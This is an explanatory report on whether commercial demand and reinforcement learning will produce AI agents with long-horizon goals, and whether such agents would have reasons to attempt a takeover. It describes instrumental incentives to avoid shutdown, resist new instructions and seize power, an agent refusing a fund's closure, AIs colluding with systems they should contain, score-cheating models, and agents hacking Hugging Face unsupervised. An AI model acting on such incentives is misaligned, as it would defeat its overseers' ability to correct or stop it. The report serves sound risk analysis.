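# Will AI be trained to pursue real-world outcomes over years, and would that give it reasons to seize power?

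## The argument and its terms

An AI agent is a program that takes actions by itself to complete a task. It might write and run code, send emails or spend money, and it checks the results before choosing its next action. Some AI safety researchers expect companies and governments to move from agents that finish a single job to agents that pursue outcomes over months or years. They worry that such agents would have reasons to attempt a takeover, in which one or more AIs gain control that humans did not grant and cannot take back.

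The worry about power-seeking AI is older than today's agents. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) broke it into six premises and put the chance of a resulting catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% a year later. Paul Christiano co-invented a training technique behind ChatGPT and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In November 2026, in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Both estimates cover every route to takeover. This report addresses the narrower question of whether AIs will care about results far enough ahead for power to be worth seizing.

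### From a year's profit to a takeover attempt

Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of one of its businesses and tells it to maximise profit over the next year. The argument for takeover risk then runs in five steps.

1. Demand: an agent that can run a business for a year is worth a lot to its owner, and rivals without one may fall behind. Developers therefore build such agents.
2. Training: developers reward the agent when its decisions lead to higher profit, so it gets better at making money over long periods.
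3. Goal: the agent comes out of training with a goal about profit, or about something that went along with profit in training, and it picks plans by how well they serve that goal over the months or years ahead.
4. Usefulness of power: money, computing power, influence over people and protection from shutdown all help with this goal, as they would with almost any other.
5. Takeover attempt: once the agent is capable enough, its best plan for reaching the goal is to take control away from humans.

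Someone can accept the first two of these claims and reject the third, for instance because they think training produces good business habits but no lasting goal. A widely read version of the argument, 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, describes an AI chief executive whose goal is to improve a company's long-term performance, with no stated end date. The agent in the example above has an end date, the close of the year, and much of the dispute depends on this difference.

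### What reinforcement learning does

Step two relies on reinforcement learning. An AI model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how probable each action is in a given situation. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, a scoring procedure gives the outcome a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that lead to higher reward more likely.

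Suppose the profit agent runs the same simulated shop three times and earns $20,000, $40,000 and $90,000, an average of $50,000. A common type of algorithm would make the choices from the third run more likely, because that run beat the average by $40,000. It would make the choices from the other two runs less likely, and would reduce those from the $20,000 run more because it fell $30,000 short of the average. After many thousands of such rounds, the model makes profitable choices fairly reliably.

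The algorithm strengthens whatever in the weights produced the high-scoring choices, without specifying a goal, and several goals could have produced the same choices. An agent would do well in the simulated shop if it cared about this year's profit, the company's wealth forever, or only its own score. Christiano thinks current training methods do produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. This is a serious problem, but it doesn't settle how far ahead a model's goals would extend, because a wish for a high score could end once the model receives it.

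### Four meanings of "long-horizon"

People use "long-horizon" for at least four properties of AI agents, and the argument is hard to assess until they come apart.

Task length is the time a skilled person would need to complete a task. An AI may finish the same task much faster.

An episode is the period in which the consequences of an AI's action can affect its reward in training. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls this the "incentivized episode" and illustrates it with a training run that starts on 1 January 2023 and ends on 1 July. The episode cannot be longer than six months, because consequences after 1 July could not have affected the weights. It can be much shorter, lasting only an hour if developers score each hour of work as it ends and ignore what follows.

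An AI's goal horizon is how far into the future it cares about the consequences of its actions. "Cares" means only that those consequences affect which plan the AI picks, and implies nothing about feelings.

Plan length, finally, is how much of the future a plan covers. Language models can write a plan of any length on request.

The company in the example could run four agents, each of them "long-horizon" in exactly one of these ways:

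| What the agent does | Task length | Episode | Goal horizon | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilds the accounting software and stops when the tests pass | A month | An afternoon | An afternoon | An afternoon |
| Answers a customer's question; developers reward it a year later if the customer has stayed | Five minutes | A year | Five minutes | One reply |
| Keeps the books in hour-long training jobs, and has come to care whether the company is rich in fifty years | An hour | An hour | Fifty years | The next entry |
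| Drafts a ten-year strategy, which a reader grades at once | Two hours | A few minutes | A few minutes | Ten years |

A long episode does not guarantee a long goal horizon. The customer-service agent may have learned only to be polite, even though its reward depended on events a year away. The bookkeeping agent has a beyond-episode goal, meaning one about consequences later than any that training rewarded or penalised. Training does not directly push an AI to care about anything past the episode, but Carlsmith points out that an AI can sometimes earn more reward by pursuing a longer-term goal than a shorter-term one.

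Demand for agents that run businesses is most obviously demand for agents that can carry out long tasks and make long plans. Step four requires agents with a long goal horizon, so the argument has to include a reason to think this demand would produce them.

The best-known chart in this area, from the AI evaluation non-profit METR, measures only task length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long human experts need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

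METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

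That is a fast trend in the difficulty of the work. METR says the time horizon is not how long an agent can act by itself, and notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems would not count as a thousand-hour task either, since anyone could split them up. Most importantly, the score does not measure what an agent cares about once the task is over. An agent that cared about nothing after the final test would get the same score for the same code as an agent with plans for the next century.

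Even as a measure of task length, the figure does not apply to all work. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents working alone in October completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, adds that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. This is a difficulty for step two, because a year's profit is slow to confirm.

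80,000 Hours uses a chart of growing task length to argue that AI systems will have long-term goals. It reasons that longer tasks require longer and more complex plans, and that an AI which models outcomes and takes steps towards them has a long-term goal "in this sense". This is fair as a definition, but a week-long task gives an AI a reason to care only about the next week, and the article later discusses AIs that would disempower humanity to influence the course of the future.

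### Instrumental incentives

An instrumental incentive is a reason to do something because it helps achieve another goal. A driver who wants to reach another city has a reason to buy fuel, whatever she plans to do there. Some things are useful for so many goals that AIs with very different goals might all pursue them. 80,000 Hours lists self-preservation, preventing changes to one's current goals, and power as examples.

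Steve Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and Nick Bostrom did so in 2012. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that power plays little explicit part in their versions. Later writers made it central. This changed the idea less than it seems, because the earlier versions already listed resources, information and better thinking, which all make an agent more able to get what it wants.

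If the profit agent were shut down in March, it would earn nothing more that year. New instructions from its developers might make it give up profit for another goal, and a bigger budget would let it buy more advertising. It therefore has reasons to avoid shutdown, resist new instructions and seek more money. Much of this is ordinary business, since managers routinely ask for bigger budgets. These incentives become a problem when the most useful form of power is one that humans have refused to grant.

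### Carlsmith's conditions for a rational takeover attempt

An AI can have an incentive to gain power without trying to take over, just as a person can have a reason to want money without robbing a bank. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) sets out three groups of further conditions that must hold for a takeover attempt to make sense from the AI's own point of view.

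The first group concerns abilities. The AI must be able to search over plans, choose one and carry it out, and this planning must drive its behaviour in the case at hand. It must be coherent enough that other priorities don't stop it from finishing the plan. Its search must also include plans for takeover, which is not a given, since people don't consider every possible way to get what they want. Someone going out for coffee, for example, doesn't consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it.

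The second group concerns the content of the AI's goals. The AI must be motivated at least partly by outcomes in the world, a condition Carlsmith calls "consequentialism". An agent that cared only about following a rule, such as entering each invoice correctly, would not meet this condition. The AI must also have an "adequate temporal horizon", meaning that it cares about outcomes far enough ahead to leave time for gaining power and then using it to serve the goal. A takeover that takes longer than five minutes would not help someone who wants coffee within five minutes.

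The third group concerns incentives overall. The AI has to prefer its favourite takeover plan to the best plan that does not involve takeover. Carlsmith names five factors that bear on this choice:

- how much the AI values the best alternative to takeover;
- how much it values the world it would have after a successful takeover;
- how strongly it objects to what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing;
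- how likely it thinks success is;
- how bad it would find a failed attempt.

A company that pays for an agent to run a business wants planning, follow-through and results in the world, and this demand gives reason to expect most of the first two groups. Carlsmith finds the argument for an adequate temporal horizon "somewhat hazier", partly because nobody knows how long the horizon must be. If developers build AIs to make money over the next year, those AIs' motivations must extend at least a year ahead. Classic arguments for AI risk often assume much more: an AI that cares about the whole future of the reachable universe. Carlsmith calls this part of the case a weak point, since the demand for profit next year does not directly support it.

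Carlsmith kept this view when he revised the conditions for his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He sees no strong argument that AIs with unbounded time horizons would be commercially useful, and he thinks many of the tasks people want done are too short to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile. He expects demand for some longer tasks, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. He also thinks an unbounded goal could arise by accident, since an AI trained to be harmless might come to care about preventing harm in the distant future. On balance, he treats AIs that meet the first two groups of conditions, or something close to them, as the default path, but he is much less sure about the third group.

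### Profit next year is not a wish about the distant future

The counterargument applies even if the company trains its agent on a full year's profit and the training works, so that the agent cares about exactly what the company asked for. The agent then places no value on profit that arrives after the books close. Its goal is bounded, meaning that consequences stop mattering to the AI after some date or once a task is done.

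To gain from a takeover, the agent would have to overpower everyone who resists and then turn its control into profit before the deadline, and each passing month leaves less time to do so. A takeover might also destroy the customers, banks and courts on which profit depends. Other buyers' goals have limits too, since they want a product by a date or growth within a budget, and they can give the agent a new instruction when the period ends. On this view, the argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "long". Buyers want agents that can do long tasks, but takeover benefits agents with long or indefinite goals, and no buyer has asked for an indefinite goal, meaning one with no date after which consequences stop mattering.

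Defenders of the argument have two main replies. The first is that a year may be long enough for a takeover, since an AI much faster and more able than any human organisation might need only weeks. The second is that training may not produce the goal the company intended. Over a one-year episode, an agent that wants the company to be rich for ever can get just as much reward as one that wants it to have a good year, so the reward alone would not distinguish between them.

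Which side is right depends on the answers to a handful of questions:

- Will buyers pay for results that lie years ahead, and would agents that pursue such results by themselves outperform people who use AI for one short task at a time?
- Can developers reward an AI for results that take months or years to appear?
- When training rewards results up to a certain date, does the AI's goal stop at that date, stop earlier or run past it?
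- How quickly could an AI gain power and put it to use, compared with the time left on its goal?
- Given enough time, would a takeover attempt still look better to the AI than the best plan that leaves humans in control?

The third and fourth questions depend on each other. If a capable AI could gain power and use it within weeks, a one-year goal would be long enough to give it a reason to do so, and the counterargument would fail even if training worked perfectly. If this would take decades, the case for takeover risk depends on training producing goals that extend much further into the future than any the company asked for.

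## What buyers would ask AI agents to achieve, and for how long

One way to reduce the risk of takeover would be to build only myopic AIs, which have a very short goal horizon, such as their current answer or next step. An AI that cares about nothing beyond the next hour has little use for power that takes a year to win. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith thought this might help, but the first problem he raised was that buyers would want AIs with longer goal horizons. People and institutions have aims years ahead, and he expected them to want AI to pursue those aims by running factories and companies, managing scientific experiments and seeking political outcomes.

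### Why long-run agents would sell

Suppose a manufacturer wants a new factory to be profitable within five years. It can't build fifty factories and keep the best one, so it has to choose a site and suppliers by predicting how they will affect later costs. Carlsmith thinks many valuable tasks require this kind of planning, including selling products, designing experiments and achieving military goals. An AI that couldn't plan this way would be useful for far fewer tasks. To be good at business strategy, an AI would also need a realistic understanding of money, rivals and influence.

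Carlsmith quotes a stronger claim from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued in 2018 that people and the free market want autonomous agents, and that everything else is a substitute. In one of his examples, a driver wants to be at her destination rather than get good advice about the route. Branwen thought that regulation and fear of disasters might slow the adoption of agents, but that there would always be pressure to adopt them. His examples are good evidence of demand for agents that finish a job by themselves, but weaker evidence about how long the agents' goals would last. The driver's goal ends when she arrives, and a search for a particular old photo ends when the photo turns up. Only one of his examples, a machine that keeps producing cash, has no obvious end.

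A company could also pursue a long-term goal without any single AI having one. Carlsmith imagines splitting a chief executive's strategic planning among several systems. One generates plans, a second predicts their effect on long-term earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into smaller tasks. Together the systems pursue long-term earnings, though none of them does so alone. People can do some of these tasks, such as judging whether a plan is acceptable.

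Competition might then lead companies to remove those people. Say an agent needs ten minutes to prepare a pricing decision and a manager needs two days to approve it. Twenty decisions, each depending on the one before, would take just over forty days with the manager and less than four hours without her. A rival that dropped the approval step could make all twenty before the first company had made one. Carlsmith expects this pressure to grow as AI systems become faster and more sophisticated, because people will increasingly slow them down. He adds that a human who doesn't meaningfully constrain the system might as well be another AI, so keeping a manager who approves everything would not be much of a safeguard.

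This pressure to remove supervision doesn't by itself make anyone's goals longer-term. A company can let an agent set prices without approval and still want results only for this quarter. But a supervisor is the person most likely to notice that an agent has started planning beyond the quarter, so removing her makes a mistake about the agent's goals more dangerous.

Carlsmith lists some reasons to expect less demand for agents that plan. Tasks such as translating text and classifying proteins don't seem to require them. Specialised products often beat general ones. For example, the best torches and cameras are better than the ones in a phone. Buyers might also avoid agents that plan because of the risks. He still thinks usefulness is the strongest reason to expect such agents, and says he would be substantially comforted if they turned out not to be uniquely useful.

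### Why buyers' goals would end

Companies mostly pay for work in pieces that have an end. A hospital that hires an agent to plan a new wing might give it eighteen months and $40 million. The hospital wants the wing to last for decades, but it can put that in the specification and inspect the building before accepting it. Once the wing is open, the agent has nothing left to achieve. Longer work usually has quarterly targets, annual budgets and reviews, and at each review the buyer can stop, extend or change the job.

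Buyers also change their minds. A company may chase growth for two years and then need cash, or it may sell the division the agent runs. An agent that valued growth for its own sake would then become a worse product, so developers have a commercial reason to avoid giving it an indefinite goal. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, a sceptic about AI doom, thinks an AI should pursue any objective only "until further notice, or unless instructed otherwise". He accepts that agents will pursue more complex objectives over longer periods and that this brings new risks, but he sees no sign that these agents care about outliving their tasks.

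Buyers may also limit what an agent gets involved in. A couple who hire a wedding planner want help with the flowers and music, but probably don't want the planner to settle a family feud to make the seating plan easier. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a financial manager, who doesn't need to know a client's preferences about politics or romantic partners. Such limits might loosen as agents improve, since a couple who trusted the planner completely might ask for help with their finances too. That would make the job broader without necessarily making it longer.

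Carlsmith has doubts about the demand for unbounded goals, which fit this counterargument. He writes in *Scheming AIs* that people plausibly have strong incentives to train AIs to pursue a company's profit in a year, and he contrasts this goal with the state of the galaxies in the year five trillion. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he adds that some people do care about the whole future but need not set their AIs to work on it directly.

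He also thinks the market mainly rewards AIs that follow instructions safely, including instructions to pursue results years away. Such an AI would take on a long-run aim only when someone told it to. One copy could spend a month on a company's growth plan while another answered a tax question and had no stake in the company's growth.

The counterargument is persuasive about indefinite goals, which buyers have little reason to request, but less reassuring about goals of five or ten years, which are ordinary for a company. Carlsmith concedes that, because people want some results of this kind, developers can't rely entirely on AIs that have no incentive to seek power. At least some AIs will have that incentive and will need other motives strong enough to outweigh it.

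The hardest cases for the counterargument are jobs where the buyer's interest clearly continues after the job ends, or has no end. The key question is whether the AI must also have an indefinite goal to do such a job well.

### A mandate renewed every year

Suppose a company appoints an agent to run a factory for 2027, then renews the appointment every year for twenty years. The company wants the factory to do well throughout, but the agent running it in 2027 needs to care only about that year's results, as long as the company measures the right ones.

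An agent with a one-year goal can cause losses that appear only after the year ends. Suppose an agent running a factory can save $200,000 by skipping maintenance in November, but this will cause a breakdown in February that costs $500,000. An agent that cares only about profit in 2027 will skip the maintenance, and the owner will lose $300,000 overall. To prevent this, the owner could have the factory valued at the end of the year and include any change in value in the agent's results. If the valuer notices the worn machine and deducts $500,000, skipping the maintenance makes the agent's result $300,000 worse. The agent then has a reason to avoid the February breakdown, even though its goal still ends in December.

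Valuers miss some problems, such as resentful staff or a damaged reputation, that might not show up in the accounts for years. An owner who has lost money this way might ask for an agent that cares about results over the next three or five years. This ordinary commercial problem creates real pressure towards longer goals. But it is a reason to add years, not to remove the time limit, because an agent that cares about the next three years already does the maintenance.

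An agent whose goal ends in December gains nothing from keeping its post in January, unless the owner treats reappointment as a mark of success. The agent then has a reason to influence whoever decides on reappointment, and a goal about one year's profit could become a goal about staying in charge. The owner can avoid setting that goal by judging each year's work without offering reappointment as a reward.

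### A role with no end date

A pension fund may owe money to people who will retire in 2070 and may keep taking on new members even after that, so nobody can say when the work of managing it will be finished. 80,000 Hours gives a more everyday example, an AI software engineer whose goal is to improve a website for its users across a wide range of uses. This work has no clear end either, because there is always something more to improve.

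Human institutions keep permanent roles filled by replacing the people in them. A fund manager might retire after six years, and the fund would hire someone else. An AI manager could instead stay in the job with a goal that always covers only the next ten years. In January 2027 the goal would cover the fund's condition up to January 2037, and a year later it would extend to January 2038. The AI could do the job for a century this way. It would undervalue investments that take more than ten years to pay off, such as slow-growing forests, unless the trustees counted the estimated value of those investments at the ten-year mark.

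Boudry's phrase "until further notice" would also fit this job, but it could describe two different agents. Suppose the trustees decide to close the fund in 2031. An agent that manages the fund because those are its current instructions would accept the new ones and start selling assets. An agent that cares about the fund's growth would have a reason to prevent the closure. Either agent might have done excellent work until then, so the trustees couldn't tell from the fund's results which one they had.

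Boudry sees no reason why a programmer or authorised controller couldn't always keep the power to overrule an AI. He thinks people assume otherwise because evolved creatures resist interference with their goals, though AIs did not evolve. This is a fair reason not to assume that AIs will resist. But the trustees need the AI to accept their decision in practice as well as on paper, and an AI could refuse for reasons unrelated to evolution, such as caring about the fund's growth.

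Carlsmith describes the agent the trustees would want more fully, comparing it to someone who works hard to save children's lives because being virtuous involves doing so. This person pursues an outcome but is motivated by a standard for their own conduct. Similarly, an AI could pursue the fund's growth because doing so is how it follows its instructions today. It would obey an order to shut down, even though it could then follow no further instructions, because it isn't trying to maximise how much it follows instructions over time.

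Carlsmith doesn't think this is easy to achieve. Someone who tells an AI to make lots of money over the next ten years also needs it to accept changes to that instruction, including changes that will leave them with less money. The better the AI is at making money, the more serious the problem if it turns out to be only weakly willing to accept those changes.

A standing role is the best case for the demand argument, even though it doesn't require an indefinite goal, because the buyer wants good results many years ahead and has no date in mind for the agent to stop. The buyer also depends much more on the agent's willingness to accept new instructions than under a one-year mandate, when the buyer could rely partly on the agent's goal ending.

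### A short task with lasting prohibitions

Buyers sometimes care about the long-term effects of a short task. *Scheming AIs* points out that if a user asks an AI for help building a bomb, the developer wants the AI to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. The developer may have trained the AI only on short conversations, but it wants the AI to be harmless over a much longer period. No one would want an AI to finish a small engineering job in a way that poisoned the drinking water a century later, either.

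A developer could try to meet these demands with an AI that cares about the distant future. For example, an AI with the indefinite goal of minimizing how many people are ever hurt by bombs would refuse to help a user make one, as the developer wanted. But it would also have reasons to interfere with other bomb-makers, to avoid shutdown so that it could continue this work, and to gain enough power to do it well.

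A rule about the AI's own actions would be enough. Carlsmith's example is a rule against lying. An agent with this rule rejects any action that involves lying, even if refusing to lie now will predictably lead it to tell five lies later. An AI with a similar rule about bombs would turn down the request without also trying to prevent explosions. The rule could apply for as long as the AI is in use without giving the AI any future result to protect.

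The drinking water is a harder example, because an agent can't tell whether an action breaks the rule without thinking about its effects. If it is choosing where to bury chemical waste, it has to estimate whether the containers will leak over the next hundred years. But it can use that estimate as a filter, rejecting every site where the risk of a leak is too high and choosing the cheapest of the others. This requires it to predict what will happen in a century but not to have a goal about it, so it has no need to search for other threats to the water supply.

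*Scheming AIs* suggests that humans could also reason about the long-run effects of an AI's proposals themselves, at least when they are using AIs for safety research. Carlsmith thinks developers might sometimes accept an AI that isn't trying to avoid harm in the distant future, for example when they want a myopic AI to monitor other systems for suspicious behaviour.

Rules have their own problems. An agent determined to make money but given a rule against lying may find a way to mislead people that doesn't count as a lie. If the rule has too little weight, the agent will break it when enough money is at stake, and if it has too much, the agent may be too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith takes these problems seriously, and they are good reasons to doubt that a prohibition will always hold. But they don't give buyers a reason to prefer an AI with an indefinite goal of preventing harm, which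 might seek power to achieve it.

### What companies sell and what they have announced

The examples 80,000 Hours gives of existing goal-directed AI products fit the counterargument well. They include research tools that plan and carry out an investigation on the internet, and self-driving cars that plan a route and adjust it along the way. The research tool is done when it has answered the question, and the car when it reaches its destination. 80,000 Hours itself says that existing systems lack the kind of long-term goals it worries about.

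The available measurements also concern fairly short jobs. METR's working-week figure measures how difficult the work is. OpenAI's estimate for research tasks of four to eight hours comes closer to measuring unsupervised work, but it doesn't show how long the agents ran or whether anyone judged them on later results.

Agents can work for longer than an afternoon. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a reader who commented on Boudry's blog, the attack continued over a weekend without human intervention. This is some evidence of how long agents can act alone, but not of demand for such long tasks, because no customer was paying for the attack.

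AI companies have announced much more ambitious plans. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI has said it intends to build systems that can "join the workforce", and that AI companies have said they want systems that outperform humans at most cognitive tasks. Many employees have no end date in their contracts, so an AI worker might have an open-ended role like the pension fund manager's. The AI chief executive in the same article is an example of what might be valuable, not a product that a company has announced.

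80,000 Hours and Carlsmith's 2021 report both argue that there would be demand for long-run agents because they would be useful, but neither gives figures on what companies delegate to agents. A survey of how many companies use agents would help only a little, because a company with a thousand agents might give each of them one-hour jobs. It would help more to know how long agents work before a person reviews them, who chooses their next objective, and whether anyone judges them on what happens after they finish.

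These details matter a great deal for automated researchers. OpenAI already aimed to build an automated alignment researcher when Carlsmith published *Scheming AIs* in 2023. Alignment research tries to make AIs behave as their developers intend, and its benefits may take years to appear, but Carlsmith thinks much of the work would not require AIs with long-term goals. AIs could write papers under the supervision of people and other AIs, run fairly short experiments, look for bugs in code and test security. If people chose which experiment to run next, the AIs might not need a long-term goal of their own.

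The main objection is that some important research may take a long time and be too hard for humans to do by themselves. People might then not know which short tasks to assign or how to combine the results. A laboratory could be tempted to let an AI direct the whole programme and pursue its aim over several years. The value of doing this depends on whether the AI would make better long-range decisions than people who used AI for the individual tasks.

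## Whether AI planners outperform people over long periods

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that a company that already has excellent AIs doing its engineering and analysis might gain very little by also handing its strategy to an AI. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and at least parts of science. They also assume, for the sake of argument, that someone could build an AI that plans and carries out strategies over years. But they doubt that it would do much better than people who use AI for shorter tasks.

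Short-term work, as they define it, produces something people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design. Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but nobody can judge a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. An AI with short-term goals can still act by itself, for example by driving a car or trading shares.

Barak and Edelman think humans would lose control only if all the powerful AIs in several key areas had long-term goals. A company or country that refused to use those AIs would then fall badly behind. Otherwise, people could use AIs with short-term goals to compete with a long-term AI and defend themselves against it, so Barak and Edelman consider it a mistake to compare a future AI with people as they are today. Christiano replied that people would then depend on some AIs to contain others. If developers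 had failed to align AIs in general, the defending AIs might join the ones they were supposed to contain.

### A human chief executive against an AI one

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AIs. If both firms have equally good engineers, the all-AI firm can win only through better leadership.

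The human chief executive's AI advisers can simulate the effects of different decisions, recommend one, and explain how it would improve something the firm can measure. For example, an adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the chief executive could check a few months later whether the share had grown.

An AI chief executive would add the most if the best strategy had no explanation of this kind. Barak and Edelman compare such a strategy to a chess program sacrificing its queen because it has an answer to every possible reply. The only full explanation might be an enormous tree of possible moves. A board of directors would have to follow the strategy blindly, perhaps for years, before it saw any benefit. Barak and Edelman doubt that boards would agree to this, since people already argue about whether human chief executives are doing well.

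Many good strategies are hard to find but easy enough to explain. Barak and Edelman point out that undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, although humanity took thousands of years to discover it. If an AI adviser works out that a firm should close a profitable factory and can show the directors why, the firm gets the benefit without putting an AI in charge. A firm run entirely by AI does better only if its strategies are too complicated to explain, or if it has to make decisions faster than a person can check them. The comparison gives little information about speed, although the delay from human approval may matter more than any difference in judgement.

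Short-term and long-term work are also harder to separate in science. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay gave the example of the mathematician Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes. The outline wasn't obviously useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. A laboratory that used AI only for work it could judge immediately might miss research programmes like Hamilton's.

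### How far ahead planning helps

Barak and Edelman doubt AI strategists mainly because the distant future is hard for anyone to predict. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple rule at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast extends further ahead, until it does no better than the average for the time of year. They expect the same in business and politics, where results depend on large numbers of people who are hard to predict, so past some point extra intelligence would no longer improve a plan.

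Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that this misapplies chaos theory, which describes systems that stay within limits, as the weather does. Next July's temperatures will probably fall within the range of past Julys, but today's measurements won't help predict where. Resources and technology, however, have kept growing, and any limits on them are too high to matter here. Barak answered that a simple rule best predicts the growth, and that the rest is mostly noise in the long run.

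Barak's answer is reasonable for forecasting growth, but a company can also change how fast it grows. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 12% because it abandons bad products sooner. After twenty years the faster firm is about 43% larger, even if neither could predict anything beyond the next year. Intelligence can therefore help over long periods without long-range forecasts.

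This supports Kosoy's view of the value of intelligence, but doesn't give the firm much reason to want an AI with a twenty-year goal. The extra two percentage points come from better decisions each year, and AI advisers with short-term goals might provide those too.

### What the test scores of leaders reveal

Barak and Edelman also argue that the people who run large organisations don't owe their positions mainly to cognitive ability. They cite data on Swedish men who took cognitive tests for the army. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which is higher than roughly 80% of men. Doctors averaged 1.2 standard deviations above the mean but earned a third as much. Barak and Edelman expect AI's main advantage to be processing large amounts of information quickly. If leadership depended mainly on that ability, they argue,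 leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

Christiano called this the weakest point in the essay. He noted that competent chief executives are quite clever, and that cognitive ability takes many forms that are only modestly correlated. He added that experience matters a great deal and that companies don't always choose the best candidate. If anything, he thought chief executives' high pay and ability to move between companies were evidence that their cognitive ability matters.

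People chosen for a job needn't have extreme scores even on an ability that is very useful in it. Suppose a board wants someone in the top tenth of the population for cognitive ability, persuasiveness and knowledge of the industry. If these traits were independent, one person in 1,000 would qualify. If the board insisted on the top 0.1% for cognitive ability, only one in 100,000 would, so it might sensibly accept a lower score to get the other two traits. A developer who could improve one ability in an AI without giving up the others would not face this trade-off. The Swedish data also come only from humans, so we can learn little from them about a planner far more capable than any human.

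Christiano agreed with Barak and Edelman that AI would probably have its greatest comparative advantage in short, well-scoped decisions. He thought deliberately focusing on such work could significantly delay when alignment failures become fatal, though not indefinitely. His most important disagreement was that AIs could acquire long-term goals even if nobody wanted them to, for example because developers had tried to train them not to cheat. This could happen even if AIs were useless as chief executives.

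### How agents perform in simulated businesses

When Barak and Edelman wrote their essay, there was little direct evidence about how well AIs could run a business. Researchers have since tested agents in several simulated businesses. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts agents in charge of NovaMind, a fictional software company, for 500 simulated days. An agent starts with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients, and its score is the cash it has at the end. If its cash falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the run ends.

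The agent can't see how satisfied its customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to estimate both from sales records, cancellations and social media posts. Spending on research may take weeks to produce any benefit. Meanwhile, customers' tastes drift, the economy rises and falls, and competitors improve their products. At the start of each simulated week, the software clears the agent's record of its earlier actions and leaves it only its instructions and a file of its own notes.

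Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. They also tested a simple program that followed fixed rules and used no language model. These are some of the results:

| Who ran the company | Final cash in best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | Not applicable |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
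| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max (Alibaba) | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | $71,000 | 1 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | $0 | 3 of 3 |

Only Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 ever finished with more than the $1 million they started with. Even these models were unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol made money in one run but went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two.

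Fable 5's best run is the clearest example of an agent accepting early losses for a later gain. Its cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 as it paid for advertising, product development and computing capacity. After many more losses and recoveries, it finished with $12.6 million. An agent trying only to maximize its cash at the end of the first month would have had no reason to spend so much.

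The rule-based program that beat every agent set its prices once, concentrated on one group of customers and spent a fixed amount each day on advertising and product development. The researchers tried 24 versions of it under the same simulated conditions and reported the best. They also had it advertise through the most effective channel, which the agents had to discover for themselves. The result shows that a well-chosen simple strategy could beat every agent in this market, but not that a human manager would have found that strategy.

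It is also unclear whether the agents struggled because the task was so long. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested finished with less cash than it started with. Most of these agents had trouble running the company at all, which makes it hard to isolate how well they plan over a year or more.

Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses in *E-Commerce Bench*, where an agent runs up to four online shops for a simulated year, starting with 100,000 yuan. They tested 18 models five times each. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, finishing with an average of about 1.43 million yuan, while the weakest model finished with about 1,100. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy.

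Many of the failures were ordinary business mistakes. Two GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt on day 17, before they had received any money from sales. The simulated shopping platform holds the proceeds of each sale for nine days after shipping, and the agent must then withdraw them. Across all the runs, agents' bank accounts were overdrawn on 177 days. On 66 of those days, the agent had enough money on the platform to cover the shortfall but hadn't withdrawn it.

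Most agents also failed to learn much from a year of experience. An agent that remembers the lowest price a supplier has accepted should be able to use it in later negotiations. Fan and colleagues compared the sequence of prices each agent paid for repeat purchases with the same prices shuffled at random. Only two of the 18 models did better than the shuffled sequence, and only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview did so by a clear margin. Alibaba developed both that model and the benchmark.

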